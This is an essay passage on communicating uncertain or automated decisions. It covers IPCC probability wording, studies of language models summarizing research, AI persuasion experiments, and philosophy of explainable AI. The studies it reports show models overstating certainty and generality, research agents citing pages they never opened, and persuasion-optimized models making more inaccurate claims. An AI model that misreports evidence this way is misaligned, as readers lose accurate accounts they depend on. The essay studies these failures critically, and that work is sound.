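| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what the IPCC's terms for probability meant to them. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% of about 10,000 people understood the terms as the IPCC intends. People tended to interpret them as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant, so they underestimated the chance of events the scientists thought probable and overestimated the chance of those they thought improbable. When the researchers printed the numbers next to the words, the share who understood them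 correctly rose to 40%.

Misreadings also vary between groups. One of the researchers told journalists that people's opinions affect how they interpret what they read. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more from the IPCC's meanings than British readers' did.

Budescu (2016) proposed that authors also be free to give a narrower range when their data allow it, such as "likely (65%–75%)". This would help with another weakness of the scale, which is that "likely" can describe both a 67% chance and a 99% chance.

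Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that IPCC scientists disagreed about the 2014 study. Shreekant Gupta thought the IPCC should consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason to change, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and raised no serious objection. His reply is reasonable for the delegates, who could ask scientists in the room, but it doesn't help newspaper readers who have never seen the table.

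Comparing the summary with its chapter would not detect this problem, because both can use "likely" correctly while readers take it to mean something else. An agency could accurately tell a citizen that she is "unlikely" to be harmed by a flood barrier and still leave her with the wrong idea of her risk.

### Do governments weaken the findings?

Ministers, journalists and negotiators quote the policymakers' summary far more than the chapters. *The Politics of Approval* describes the approval session as the last chance to shape the report "in its most significant form", and governments with an interest in the wording know this.

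EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* relays a published account of the session for the latest Synthesis Report, which draws together the other AR6 reports. According to that account, the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among the governments that weakened the message. In one case, Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the statement did not appear.

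Defenders of the process reply that the scientists can refuse an amendment that contradicts the evidence. They also value the governments' agreement, because a government that has approved a finding line by line can't easily dismiss it later.

This reply works well against false statements but badly against omissions. If governments delete a true sentence about fossil fuels, the summary is still consistent with every chapter, so scientists checking it against the chapters have no ground to object, even though the cause of warming is surely a difference-maker. The better defence is that the governments could not remove the evidence from the full reports, where anyone can read how much carbon dioxide comes from burning fossil fuels, although people who read only the summary will still miss it.

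### How AI models summarize research papers

Scientists also often overstate their findings when they summarize their own work. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a language model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than the discussion sections of the same papers, so an AI system that reads only abstracts is working from overstated findings.

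Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested what models add to this. They collected 4,900 summaries of abstracts and articles from ten models, and looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

- A result about particular patients becomes a claim about patients in general.
- A past-tense result becomes a present-tense one ("did not increase" becomes "does not increase").
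- A finding becomes a recommendation.

For example, one abstract concluded that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". A doctor who read only the summary would not know that the conclusion covered 26 weeks and made no general claim about safety.

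The table gives results for 100 medical abstracts. The researchers first asked some models only to summarize, then asked them again with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Broad conclusion, simple request | Broad conclusion, accuracy requested |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
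| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these models' summaries worse, and Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's wording is, did help. At zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

They then compared several models with experts who summarize medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds that a model's summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's. The difference in frequency is smaller than that ratio. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, about 68% of the models' would have.

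Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were true, and some probably were. A reader may want to know what a drug does now, not what it did to 400 people in a trial. But someone who asks for a summary of a paper should get what the paper claims. The comparison also makes people look more careful than they generally are, because the human summaries were written by specialists for other specialists, and they have less reason to exaggerate than a university press office does.

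Readers may also disagree about what the broader claims mean. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (*Generics in science communication*, 2025) warn that different audiences can interpret a sentence like "statins reduce cardiovascular events" differently because it doesn't specify how many patients benefit.

### Newer models

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to rewrite single sentences from research papers and X-ray reports. One report described what the X-ray showed as possibly due to lung disease, and the model's paraphrase left out "possibly". A second model, which the researchers had checked against human judgments, decided whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original.

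When five models rewrote scientific findings as news, between 44% and 75% of their sentences expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Of the news sentences people had written about the same findings, 24% did, though Belem and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled comparison. Larger models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of its sentences, more often raising it than lowering it. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46%, but lowered it in about two-thirds of those cases.

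Rewriting a text repeatedly could make it sound increasingly certain. After one paraphrase, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain than the originals, and the share rose to 40% after five. An agency that used a model to turn a technical report into a summary, the summary into a briefing and the briefing into a letter could lose more of the report's stated uncertainty at each stage.

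Instructions to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the same certainty reduced changes in news sentences from 64% to 42% on average. People disagreed a good deal about which of two sentences sounded more certain, so these percentages are rough.

Not every test finds distortion. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about cancer research papers, and none of the 75 answers from either model contained an invented or distorted claim. Most left out something that the experts had included. The models were answering specific questions about a paper they had been given, which may be easier than drawing a conclusion from many papers.

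Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied that harder task. They gave research questions to seven systems that search for documents and write reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one program searched the cited documents for support and another for limits and contrary findings. A third then scored the conclusion from 1, faithful to the evidence, to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues treat 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe. On one of their four sets of questions, the results were:

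| System | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The true rates may be lower. When a person scored a sample of the conclusions, they agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more.

The systems also cited mostly pages they had not opened. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, relying on search snippets for the rest. Giving them the full documents or telling them to match their claims to the evidence each made a modest difference on its own. Doing both cut the share of misleading conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5.

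### Who follows the references

A citation is useful only if somebody can check it and has a reason to. In 2010 the IPCC admitted that a chapter of its 2007 report had poor evidence for saying that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Glaciologists had followed the chapter's citation to a report by the conservation group WWF, and from there to a magazine article. The IPCC now has a protocol for investigating possible errors.

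Most citizens will never check a summary against its sources, but they benefit when others do. Governments that dislike a finding, scientists with rival theories and campaigners on both sides all have a motive to look for mistakes in an IPCC summary, and they can read the chapters it is based on. Singha Roy and colleagues could expose the overstated AI reports because they had access to the cited documents. If a company keeps a model's chain of thought private, nobody outside the company can check a summary of it this way.

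Publishing superhuman reasoning in its original form would not be enough, because no rival expert could assess it. An agency could add layers between the original and the summary, each a little simpler than the one below, and have one program search the layer below for support and another search it for omissions, as Singha Roy and colleagues did. People could then audit the upper layers themselves, but they would have to trust the programs for the lowest ones.

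IPCC summaries also have less to explain than an agency's letter would. The rules require them to be "policy-relevant but policy-neutral", so they report that the planet has warmed by 1.07 °C without telling any government to tax petrol. A citizen can accept that figure and still oppose the tax. A letter about a flood barrier would have to explain both the forecast and why the agency chose that town.

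## Giving each citizen a different explanation

The IPCC writes one summary for everybody, so a farmer and a minister who disagree about climate change can argue over the same sentence. An agency with a language model could instead send each resident a different letter about a flood barrier, tailored to what it knows about her. She might find it easier to follow, but neighbours would no longer have a common text to argue about, and a journalist who obtained one letter would know little about the others.

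*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* describes this loss in medical advice. A chatbot merges many sources into one account, smooths over their disagreements and adapts the result to the user. Anyone can see what a page of search results ranks first, but it is harder to find out what a private answer left out or what aims shaped it.

### The case for tailoring

People differ in what they already know, so one text rarely suits everyone. When help that beginners need gets in the way of experts, education researchers call it the expertise reversal effect. According to *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning*, readers who knew little about a subject understood a text more deeply when it spelled things out, while readers who knew a lot did better with a leaner version. Similarly, *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* reports that extra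 text alongside an animation helped novices, but experts did better without it. However, *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* notes that some studies found worked examples more useful to students who already knew more.

People also differ in language and in how much time they have. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care. One of them worked with four trainees from India who still struggled with German despite regular lessons. Staff wanted only the main point on busy shifts but put up with more detail on quiet evenings. The study is small and shows what people want from an explanation, which may differ from what helps them understand it.

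Tests of comprehension are more useful, and a good starting point is the effect of simplification alone. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), researchers at Google gave 4,563 people either an original text, on subjects such as law, finance and medicine, or a version that a language model had simplified without tailoring it to individual readers. Readers of the simplified version scored 3.9 percentage points higher on comprehension questions.

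*ReLay* (2026) compared a fixed plain-language summary written by experts with an interactive one that a language model adapted to the reader's questions. On average, people understood more with the adapted version and rated it higher. Readers with more trust in scientific journals understood the fixed summary better, but trust made no such difference with the adapted one. The adapted summary also had a different author and let people ask questions, so tailoring may explain only part of the gains. The gains did not vary systematically with education, health literacy or familiarity with the topic, so it is unclear which facts about a person an agency would need to know to tailor its explanations.

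In *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), researchers explained a recommendation to 122 people, ordering the information for each person according to how they had interpreted earlier texts. People understood the explanation better with this method than with any of three other ordering methods, but they were not reliably more likely to accept the recommendation.

Models can also write explanations at the wrong level. In *ELI-Why* (2025), people acting as teachers read explanations that a model had written for a particular education level and said which level each seemed to suit. Mismatches occurred at every level. Along with the mixed results of tailored tutoring programs, this suggests that an agency should test its letters on readers rather than assume that a letter "for beginners" suits beginners.

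To limit tailoring, Meske and colleagues also propose that designers give up completeness before faithfulness (which they call "fidelity"). An explanation may leave out computational steps or secondary factors, or describe the decision more coarsely, as long as it is labeled as approximate and everything left in it is true of the decision. It may never include a reason that the system did not use. They treat plausibility as a separate quality that can't make up for a lack of faithfulness, and they want stricter checks as the stakes rise.

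This sensible rule would stop an agency from inventing reasons to please people, but it doesn't specify which factors are secondary. Meske and colleagues leave that choice to experts in the field and the organisation that runs the system. An agency that sends thousands of different letters would then decide, perhaps letter by letter, what each citizen doesn't need to know. Even if every statement were true, the agency could include only those likely to win people over.

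### What persuasion experiments measure

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested whether personal data makes a language model more persuasive. They had 900 people debate online for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. They randomly assigned each participant a topic, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and a side to argue. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

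The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

An 81.2% increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance to 64%. Only the last row shows a clear difference from the human opponent, because the other two intervals include zero.

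Many readers took this as proof that tailoring made GPT-4 more persuasive, and the original article reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) later reported a calculation error. If personal data made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, not 4% as first reported, and the usual cutoff for significance is 5%. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than people, but not that the data was the reason.

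A much larger study found that personal data makes language models slightly more persuasive. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on personal details as well. These methods added 0.43 points on average to an effect of 8.5 points, and none added more than one point.

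Other changes mattered more, and they tended to make the models less accurate.

| What changed | Persuasion (points) | Claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence | +2.29 | −16, for one version of GPT-4o |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.50 | −12.53 |

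The most persuasive models made many claims that could be checked, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI designed to be as persuasive as possible would make 22.5 such claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and that 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16%. The inaccuracies seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than a cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

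Smaller studies of personalization also give mixed results. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, found that political messages fitted to people's demographic details were no more persuasive than others, though the two researchers expected future experiments to find some advantage. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalized appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other. In both studies, appeals written for a different kind of person than the reader did worse than generic ones.

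The newest experiments compare AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues in advance. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, but making the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person did. Without those limits, the AI sent 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

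Hackenburg and colleagues also asked the listeners whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. People were about as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. In the same experiments, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

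The participants were paid volunteers discussing issues by text, with less at stake than someone who has just learned that floodwater will reach her house. At follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Residents might resist a chatbot's account of the barrier for longer, or abandon it sooner.

But the experiments do show that acceptance is weak evidence of justification. Salvi and colleagues assigned sides at random, so GPT-4 with personal data moved people towards whichever side it was given to defend. If one method can persuade people of both a policy and its opposite, we can't infer from their agreement which is better justified. When a resident accepts her letter, the agency learns only that she found it plausible that day. Her refusal may be more informative, because a resident who understands a clear letter and still objects may have found a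 consideration that the agency missed.

### Different reasons for one law

Some philosophers would see nothing wrong with giving people different reasons. Suppose a law closes large shops on Sundays. A churchgoer supports it because she thinks Sunday is holy, and a shop worker supports it because he wants a day off with his children. Convergence theorists such as Gaus and Vallier think this can be enough to justify the law, even if neither would accept the other's reason. They argue that people who disagree reasonably about religion and morality will also have different reasons for their laws, and that it is unfair to ask believers to set theirs aside.

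Consensus theorists such as Rawls and the philosopher Jonathan Quong want laws to be justified by something citizens share. Quong thinks citizens should appeal to shared political values, such as freedom, equality and fairness, when they justify laws to each other, even if they weigh those values differently. On this view, the government should be able to defend Sunday closing to both people on the same ground, perhaps that workers with little bargaining power deserve protected time off. The churchgoer may still have her religious reason, since Rawls expected citizens to support shared principles from within their own faiths and philosophies.

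The convergence side accepts that the churchgoer and the shop worker can have different reasons to support the law, but this doesn't justify an agency in sending them different accounts of how the law came about, because its history is the same for everyone. Suppose ministers proposed the law because unions asked for it. The government could tell the churchgoer that the law also protects the Sabbath, which may be an excellent reason for her to support it. If the government told her that ministers had acted *in order to* protect the Sabbath, it would be lying to her.

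The same goes for the flood barrier. An agency could point out to an angler that the chosen site leaves a spawning ground undisturbed, and he may accept the decision for that reason. It could not truthfully tell him that the system took the fish into account if the system only added up damage, cost and downstream harm. A letter could safely contain both kinds of statement if it kept them in separate parts. The part on how the system decided would be the same for everyone, while the part on why this reader might accept the result could vary.

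Rawls set a similar condition on people who argue from premises they don't hold. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, he allows a citizen to reason from what she takes to be another person's religion to show him that he can accept a political principle. He calls this conjecture. She must be sincere and say openly that she does not assert those premises herself. An agency writing to the churchgoer could meet this condition by telling her that the Sabbath may be her reason but was not the government's.

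Rawls also had a *publicity condition*. In a well-ordered society, citizens accept the same principles of justice and know that others accept them. The full justification of those principles is publicly known, or at least available to anyone who looks for it. Separate private letters could violate the spirit of this condition even if every letter were true. If a resident thinks the agency undervalued people's homes, she will have trouble persuading her neighbour to object with her when his letter never mentioned that the agency had put a value on them.

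A convergence theorist might reply that the two neighbours don't need common grounds, because the barrier is justified if each of them has a sufficient reason to accept it. On this view, people don't even need to hear the reasons. But then the letters don't justify the barrier, and the agency can't cite them as proof that it is justified.

Convergence theorists also have their own reason to want the facts made public. They let a citizen's personal convictions count against a law as well as for it, so her religious or moral objection can defeat the law's justification to her. An official can't know every such conviction in advance, so if he tells her only what he thinks she cares about, he may leave out a fact she would have objected to. Gaus asked whether a person's reason would survive new information. If she would stop accepting the barrier after reading her neighbour's letter, her acceptance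 fails his test too.

### Comparing two letters

Officials could check letters explaining a decision before sending them. The letters should not contradict each other about which factors made a difference to the decision, and all of them should be based on one record that anyone can read.

Take the flood barrier after the new survey. The record would contain these figures, in millions of pounds:

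| Town | Damage avoided | Cost | Downstream harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 45 | 15 |
| B | 80 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

Town B gets the barrier. The agency sends an engineer all eight figures and explains that the system counts a pound of downstream harm the same as a pound of building costs. It tells someone who is still learning English that the two barriers cost the same, that Town A's would protect more property but send much more water to people downstream, and that Town B's came out slightly ahead when the system counted both.

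These letters pass because both readers would say yes if asked whether Town A would have done better with less harm downstream. The engineer could add that Town A would have won by 30 to 20 at £30 million. The second reader couldn't work that out, but nothing in her letter contradicts it. The agency has given her fewer details but the same difference-makers. It should probably add a sentence explaining the equal weighting, since she might object to it.

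Now suppose the agency knows that one resident campaigns against wasteful spending and another volunteers for a river charity. It tells the campaigner that Town B won because its barrier was cheaper, and the volunteer that Town B won because Town A's barrier would have harmed too many people downstream. Each letter may convince its reader. But when they compare letters and ask what would have happened if the harm downstream of Town A had been £30 million, the volunteer will say that Town A might have won, and the campaigner will say that it would have made no difference. The record shows that the barriers cost the same, so the campaigner's letter is false.

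Omissions are harder to catch. The agency could tell people living downstream of Town B only that the new barrier will prevent £80 million of damage at a cost of £40 million. Both figures are true, and neither conflicts with the volunteer's letter. But the downstream residents' letter would leave out the £20 million of harm to them, which would be explanation hacking. The requirement therefore has to count a missing difference-maker as a contradiction, because people reasonably assume that a letter explaining a decision includes whatever decided it. Adding that "other factors were also considered" would not be enough, since a reader can't look up a factor if she doesn't know what it is.

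Under the rule, the agency can still tailor the language, vocabulary, examples, amount of detail and order of an explanation. The experiment with 122 people suggests that changing the order alone can improve understanding. The agency can't change which factors decided the matter or whether each counted for or against the outcome.

Comparison alone would not be enough, because it detects only differences. If every letter gave less harm downstream as the reason for the choice of town, but the system had really chosen by property values, the neighbours would all agree and all be wrong. Similarly, conflicting letters would expose a human simulator, the reporter that tells people what they would have concluded anyway, if residents began with different beliefs, but not if they all began with the same mistake. The second half of the requirement therefore asks for a common record. In Meske and colleagues'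 example of a refused loan, an auditor receives a technical report on the factors, while the applicant receives a story in plain words. The report is something like a common record, because the auditor could check whether the story names the factors ranked highest in it, and so could the applicant if the lender gave her both.

Few people will compare their letters with a neighbour's. An ombudsman could do it for them by requesting letters for a thousand made-up residents with different jobs, beliefs and levels of education, then checking what each letter implies would happen under the same few changes to the figures. The agency should also write every letter directly from the record rather than by rewording another letter. Models that paraphrase a text repeatedly can make it sound more certain each time, so two letters based on the same facts could end up expressing different degrees of certainty.

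Decisions about individuals need a slightly different version. Two people who were refused a benefit may properly receive different reasons if one has too much income and the other has too much in savings. Neither should have to publish her bank statements, so the open record would contain the rules and the factors. The test would be whether the first person's letter correctly implies what the decision would have been if she had the second person's savings.

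Two neighbours couldn't settle an argument by looking up everything a superhuman system computed, because they couldn't understand it. They would need a common record they can read, such as a list of the factors that testers found had made a difference to the decisions. Letters based on that list could agree with it and with one another, but they would still omit any factor the testers missed.

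## Whether an accurate simplification can justify a decision

Even if an agency's letters agree with one another and with a record anyone can read, a resident may still ask whether the letters justify the barrier. Some philosophers think an institution can't justify an automated decision unless it can explain how the system reached it. Others think the system's own reasoning hardly matters if there are good reasons for its decision.

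### The duty to explain

In 2021 the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure used Rawls's idea of public reason to argue that organisations should be legally required to show they can explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's rights, opportunities and wellbeing. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the "political response" to critics of explainable AI. On this view, institutions owe people reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests, and they need explainable systems to give those reasons.

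Critics often answer that human minds are opaque too. Maclure replies that this compares a machine with an isolated individual. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) summarises his argument that norms and social checks surround human decisions and can make up for one person's limited self-knowledge. For example, a judge may misunderstand her own motives, but she has to publish her reasoning, and a higher court can overturn her decision.

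According to Binns, an organisation is accountable to someone if it has to justify its conduct to that person and may face a sanction if the justification is inadequate. A bank, for instance, might have to reconsider a loan. If the bank's own standards determine what counts as adequate, accountability may become a formality, but if each customer's standards do, a customer with unusual views could reject even the most accurate and ethical system. Binns therefore wants both sides to appeal to standards that all reasonable people could accept.

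Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, adds that an institution acting in a society's name must act for the right reasons, so people need to know what its reasons were. He thinks institutions owe these explanations mainly to the public as a whole, and only secondarily to the person affected. He compares a society that can't get such explanations with a man who runs his life by his horoscope and so doesn't really govern himself. The comparison is persuasive partly because horoscopes are useless. Following a system that was usually right would be less foolish, though Lazar could reply that the follower still wouldn't be deciding anything.

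Lazar wants institutions to disclose the values that engineers build into a complex model, though he doesn't think they have to explain in detail how it works. He notes that the makers of COMPAS tried to make it fair, but asks why a company's staff should choose which conception of fairness to use. In the flood barrier example, the comparable choice is to count a pound of damage to homes the same as a pound of building costs.

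### Testing a system instead of explaining it

Maclure's appeal to institutions could also support the opposite conclusion. If courts and professional norms can make up for the opacity of a judge's mind, regulators might make up for the opacity of a machine. Da Silva takes roughly this view of medical AI.

Da Silva reads the political response in two ways. On the first reading, decisions must rest on knowledge of how the system works. He thinks this version faces the usual problems, since opaque systems are often more accurate and explanation tools often fail to improve understanding. The second reading requires only reasons why hospitals are allowed to use the system. A regulator can give those reasons after testing the system, without knowing how it reaches each result. Da Silva defends at least the lower-risk uses of opaque medical AI on this basis, and accepts that explanation tools may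 help the reviewers.

Rawls's definition of public reasons gives this view some support. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) quotes him as including the methods of science and its uncontroversial conclusions. For example, a regulator might report that a program missed fewer tumours than doctors did in a large trial. Most citizens accept trials as a method, even if nobody can say how the program spots them.

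A trial can measure what patients and doctors care about because they agree that missing a tumour is bad, but no trial could settle how much weight the barrier system should give to homes, because residents disagree about that. Abiri also holds that public authorities must be able to connect an outcome to the relevant facts and rules in a way that the people affected can follow. A safety certificate for the whole system doesn't show a woman whose street will flood how the facts and rules led to that outcome.

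### Do officials explain themselves any better?

An agency that has to explain individual decisions could still object that its staff have never met a high standard of explanation. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues worry that people demand too much of automated systems, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

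Peters describes an experiment that supporters of this view cite. Researchers asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to show them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. An official who refuses a benefit might likewise give a sincere explanation that has little to do with why she refused it. If the public accepts her explanation, it seems unfair to reject a similar one from a machine.

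Peters replies that giving a reason affects what a person does next. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience commits herself to treating other applicants the same way. If she doesn't, people will criticise her for inconsistency, so she has a motive to make her later decisions fit her explanation. In follow-ups to the photograph experiment, people kept choosing the face they had given reasons for instead of their original choice. In another study, researchers misled people about which side of a political question they had supported. The resulting change of opinion was still there a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for it.

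Post hoc explanation tools have no such effect on the models they explain. If a tool reports that a model relies on age when it really relies on ethnicity, the model will go on relying on ethnicity. Peters concludes that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than automated ones.

This is a good answer to the claim that people and machines are equally opaque, but it helps future claimants more than the present one. An official who invents a reason and then sticks to it has still misinformed the first person she gave it to. Peters also takes the rarity of complaints about inconsistency as a sign that people mostly live up to their stated reasons. But claimants seldom see each other's files, so an official's inconsistency might go unnoticed for years.

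An agency could publish its reason for one decision, check the system's later decisions against that reason, and either overrule the ones that don't fit or explain them in public. Peters thinks people do something similar out of habit, but warns that forcing an opaque model to follow its own simplified explanation would sacrifice the accuracy that made it worth using. The system would lose less accuracy if the agency committed itself on only a few points, such as the weight it gives to homes.

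### Why should the explanation match the system's reasoning?

Lazar thinks people need to know an institution's actual reasons. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu disagree in *Justifiability and AI* (2026). They distinguish a *motivating reason*, which moves someone to act, from a *normative reason*, which counts in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because the blood service will test it and tell him if he has an infection. His motive explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting patients at risk.

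An act can also have a bad motive and a good justification. A minister might put a hospital in a town because her brother lives there, and the town might also have the longest ambulance journeys in the country. Those journeys give residents a strong reason to accept the hospital, even if they object to her motive.

Babic and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are supposed to give motivating reasons but don't. They want institutions to offer normative reasons instead, and conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable system even if nobody can explain it. They compare this with an appeal court, where the judge considers whether the trial judge's written reasons are sound. She doesn't ask what really moved him, even if she suspects that he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor.

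On this view, to justify the barrier, the agency needs only a short argument that people can assess for themselves. Suppose the system chose Town A through reasoning nobody could follow. If officials can show that Town A's barrier would do more good than Town B's, after allowing for the costs and the harm downstream, it isn't obvious what residents would gain from learning how the system reached its choice. A mathematician can likewise accept a theorem because of a proof she has checked, without knowing how anyone found it. The public justification principle also seems to favour this view, because it requires each person to have a sufficient reason to accept a decision, however the decision came about.

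### When an independent argument is enough

An independent argument can be enough to justify a decision if people can check its premises without relying on the system, and if it supports the decision over the alternatives. The choice between two towns could meet both requirements if surveyors had estimated the damage, costs and harm. It would fail the first requirement if the only evidence about the harm downstream was the system's own forecast. Residents would then need a reason to trust the forecast, such as the system's record on past floods.

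The second requirement is harder to meet for complicated decisions. Suppose the system had picked one plan from thousands of combinations of barriers, pumps and evacuation routes. Officials might show on a single page that the plan stays within budget and protects more homes than doing nothing. Many residents could reasonably accept it on that basis. But the page wouldn't show that it was better than a plan that spared a particular street, which is probably what people on that street want to know.

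How a decision was made can also affect whether it is justified. Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter to the appeal judge, though they treat this as an extreme exception. Discrimination is a more ordinary case. If a bank refuses a woman's application because of her sex, it wrongs her even if her debts would have been a good reason to refuse. If the bank only had to give some good reason, it could cite her debts and never check whether it had refused her because of her sex.

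Their main example, a queue for donated kidneys, raises the same problem. A hundred patients are waiting. Fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health, and fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health. An algorithm places every white patient ahead of every Black one. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this to Tom, a Black patient in 57th place, but they allow that someone might try if the places had been drawn at random. So the same queue could be justified or not depending on how it came about, and an official who told Tom about a random draw would have to be telling the truth. (Tom would have good grounds for doubt, since a fair draw would put all fifty white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts.)

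An institution that looks for a supporting argument after it has decided will usually find one. Babic and colleagues recognise that justifications could become "a sort of opiate for the masses", and they think people should do the moral reasoning instead of automating it. An agency would ignore this advice if it asked a language model for the most acceptable argument for whatever the system had chosen. The persuasion experiments suggest that the model could have written an equally convincing letter for the other town.

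### Contesting a decision

The comparison with an appeal court also suggests why stated reasons need some connection to the decision. An appeal court can reverse a trial judge's decision if his written reasons are legally unsound, so those reasons have consequences even if they weren't why he decided as he did. But if the agency's argument for the barrier played no part in its decision, the decision will stand even if a resident shows that the argument contains a serious mistake, and the agency can look for another argument.

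*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) also connects explanation with the ability to contest a decision. A person may accept every fact in her file and still think the decision-maker reasoned badly from those facts. She can't challenge that reasoning without knowing what it was, and she can't learn it from statistics on the system's accuracy. Officials trying to prevent a mistake from recurring have a similar problem, because they may not know why the system made it.

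Some philosophers reply that accuracy matters more than explanation, because a more accurate system makes fewer harmful mistakes. Buijsman answers that most important decisions also involve a person, who may use an accurate system badly. In one experiment he cites, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with a more accurate AI assistant did worse than those with a less accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. An official who signs off a superhuman system's decisions could likewise reject good advice or make too little effort.

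Buijsman admits that the usual explanation tools have done little to improve such results, but explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check have sometimes helped. Schmidt and Baum argue that an official in this position can't be responsible for her decision unless she has an explanation of the system's recommendation.

Buijsman's solution is to use opaque systems in ways that let people explain the final decision without referring to the system. One medical system suggests tests that would help determine whether a patient has sepsis, and the doctor then makes the diagnosis from the results. A health insurer lets its system approve claims but not refuse them, so an employee has examined every refused claim and can explain the refusal.

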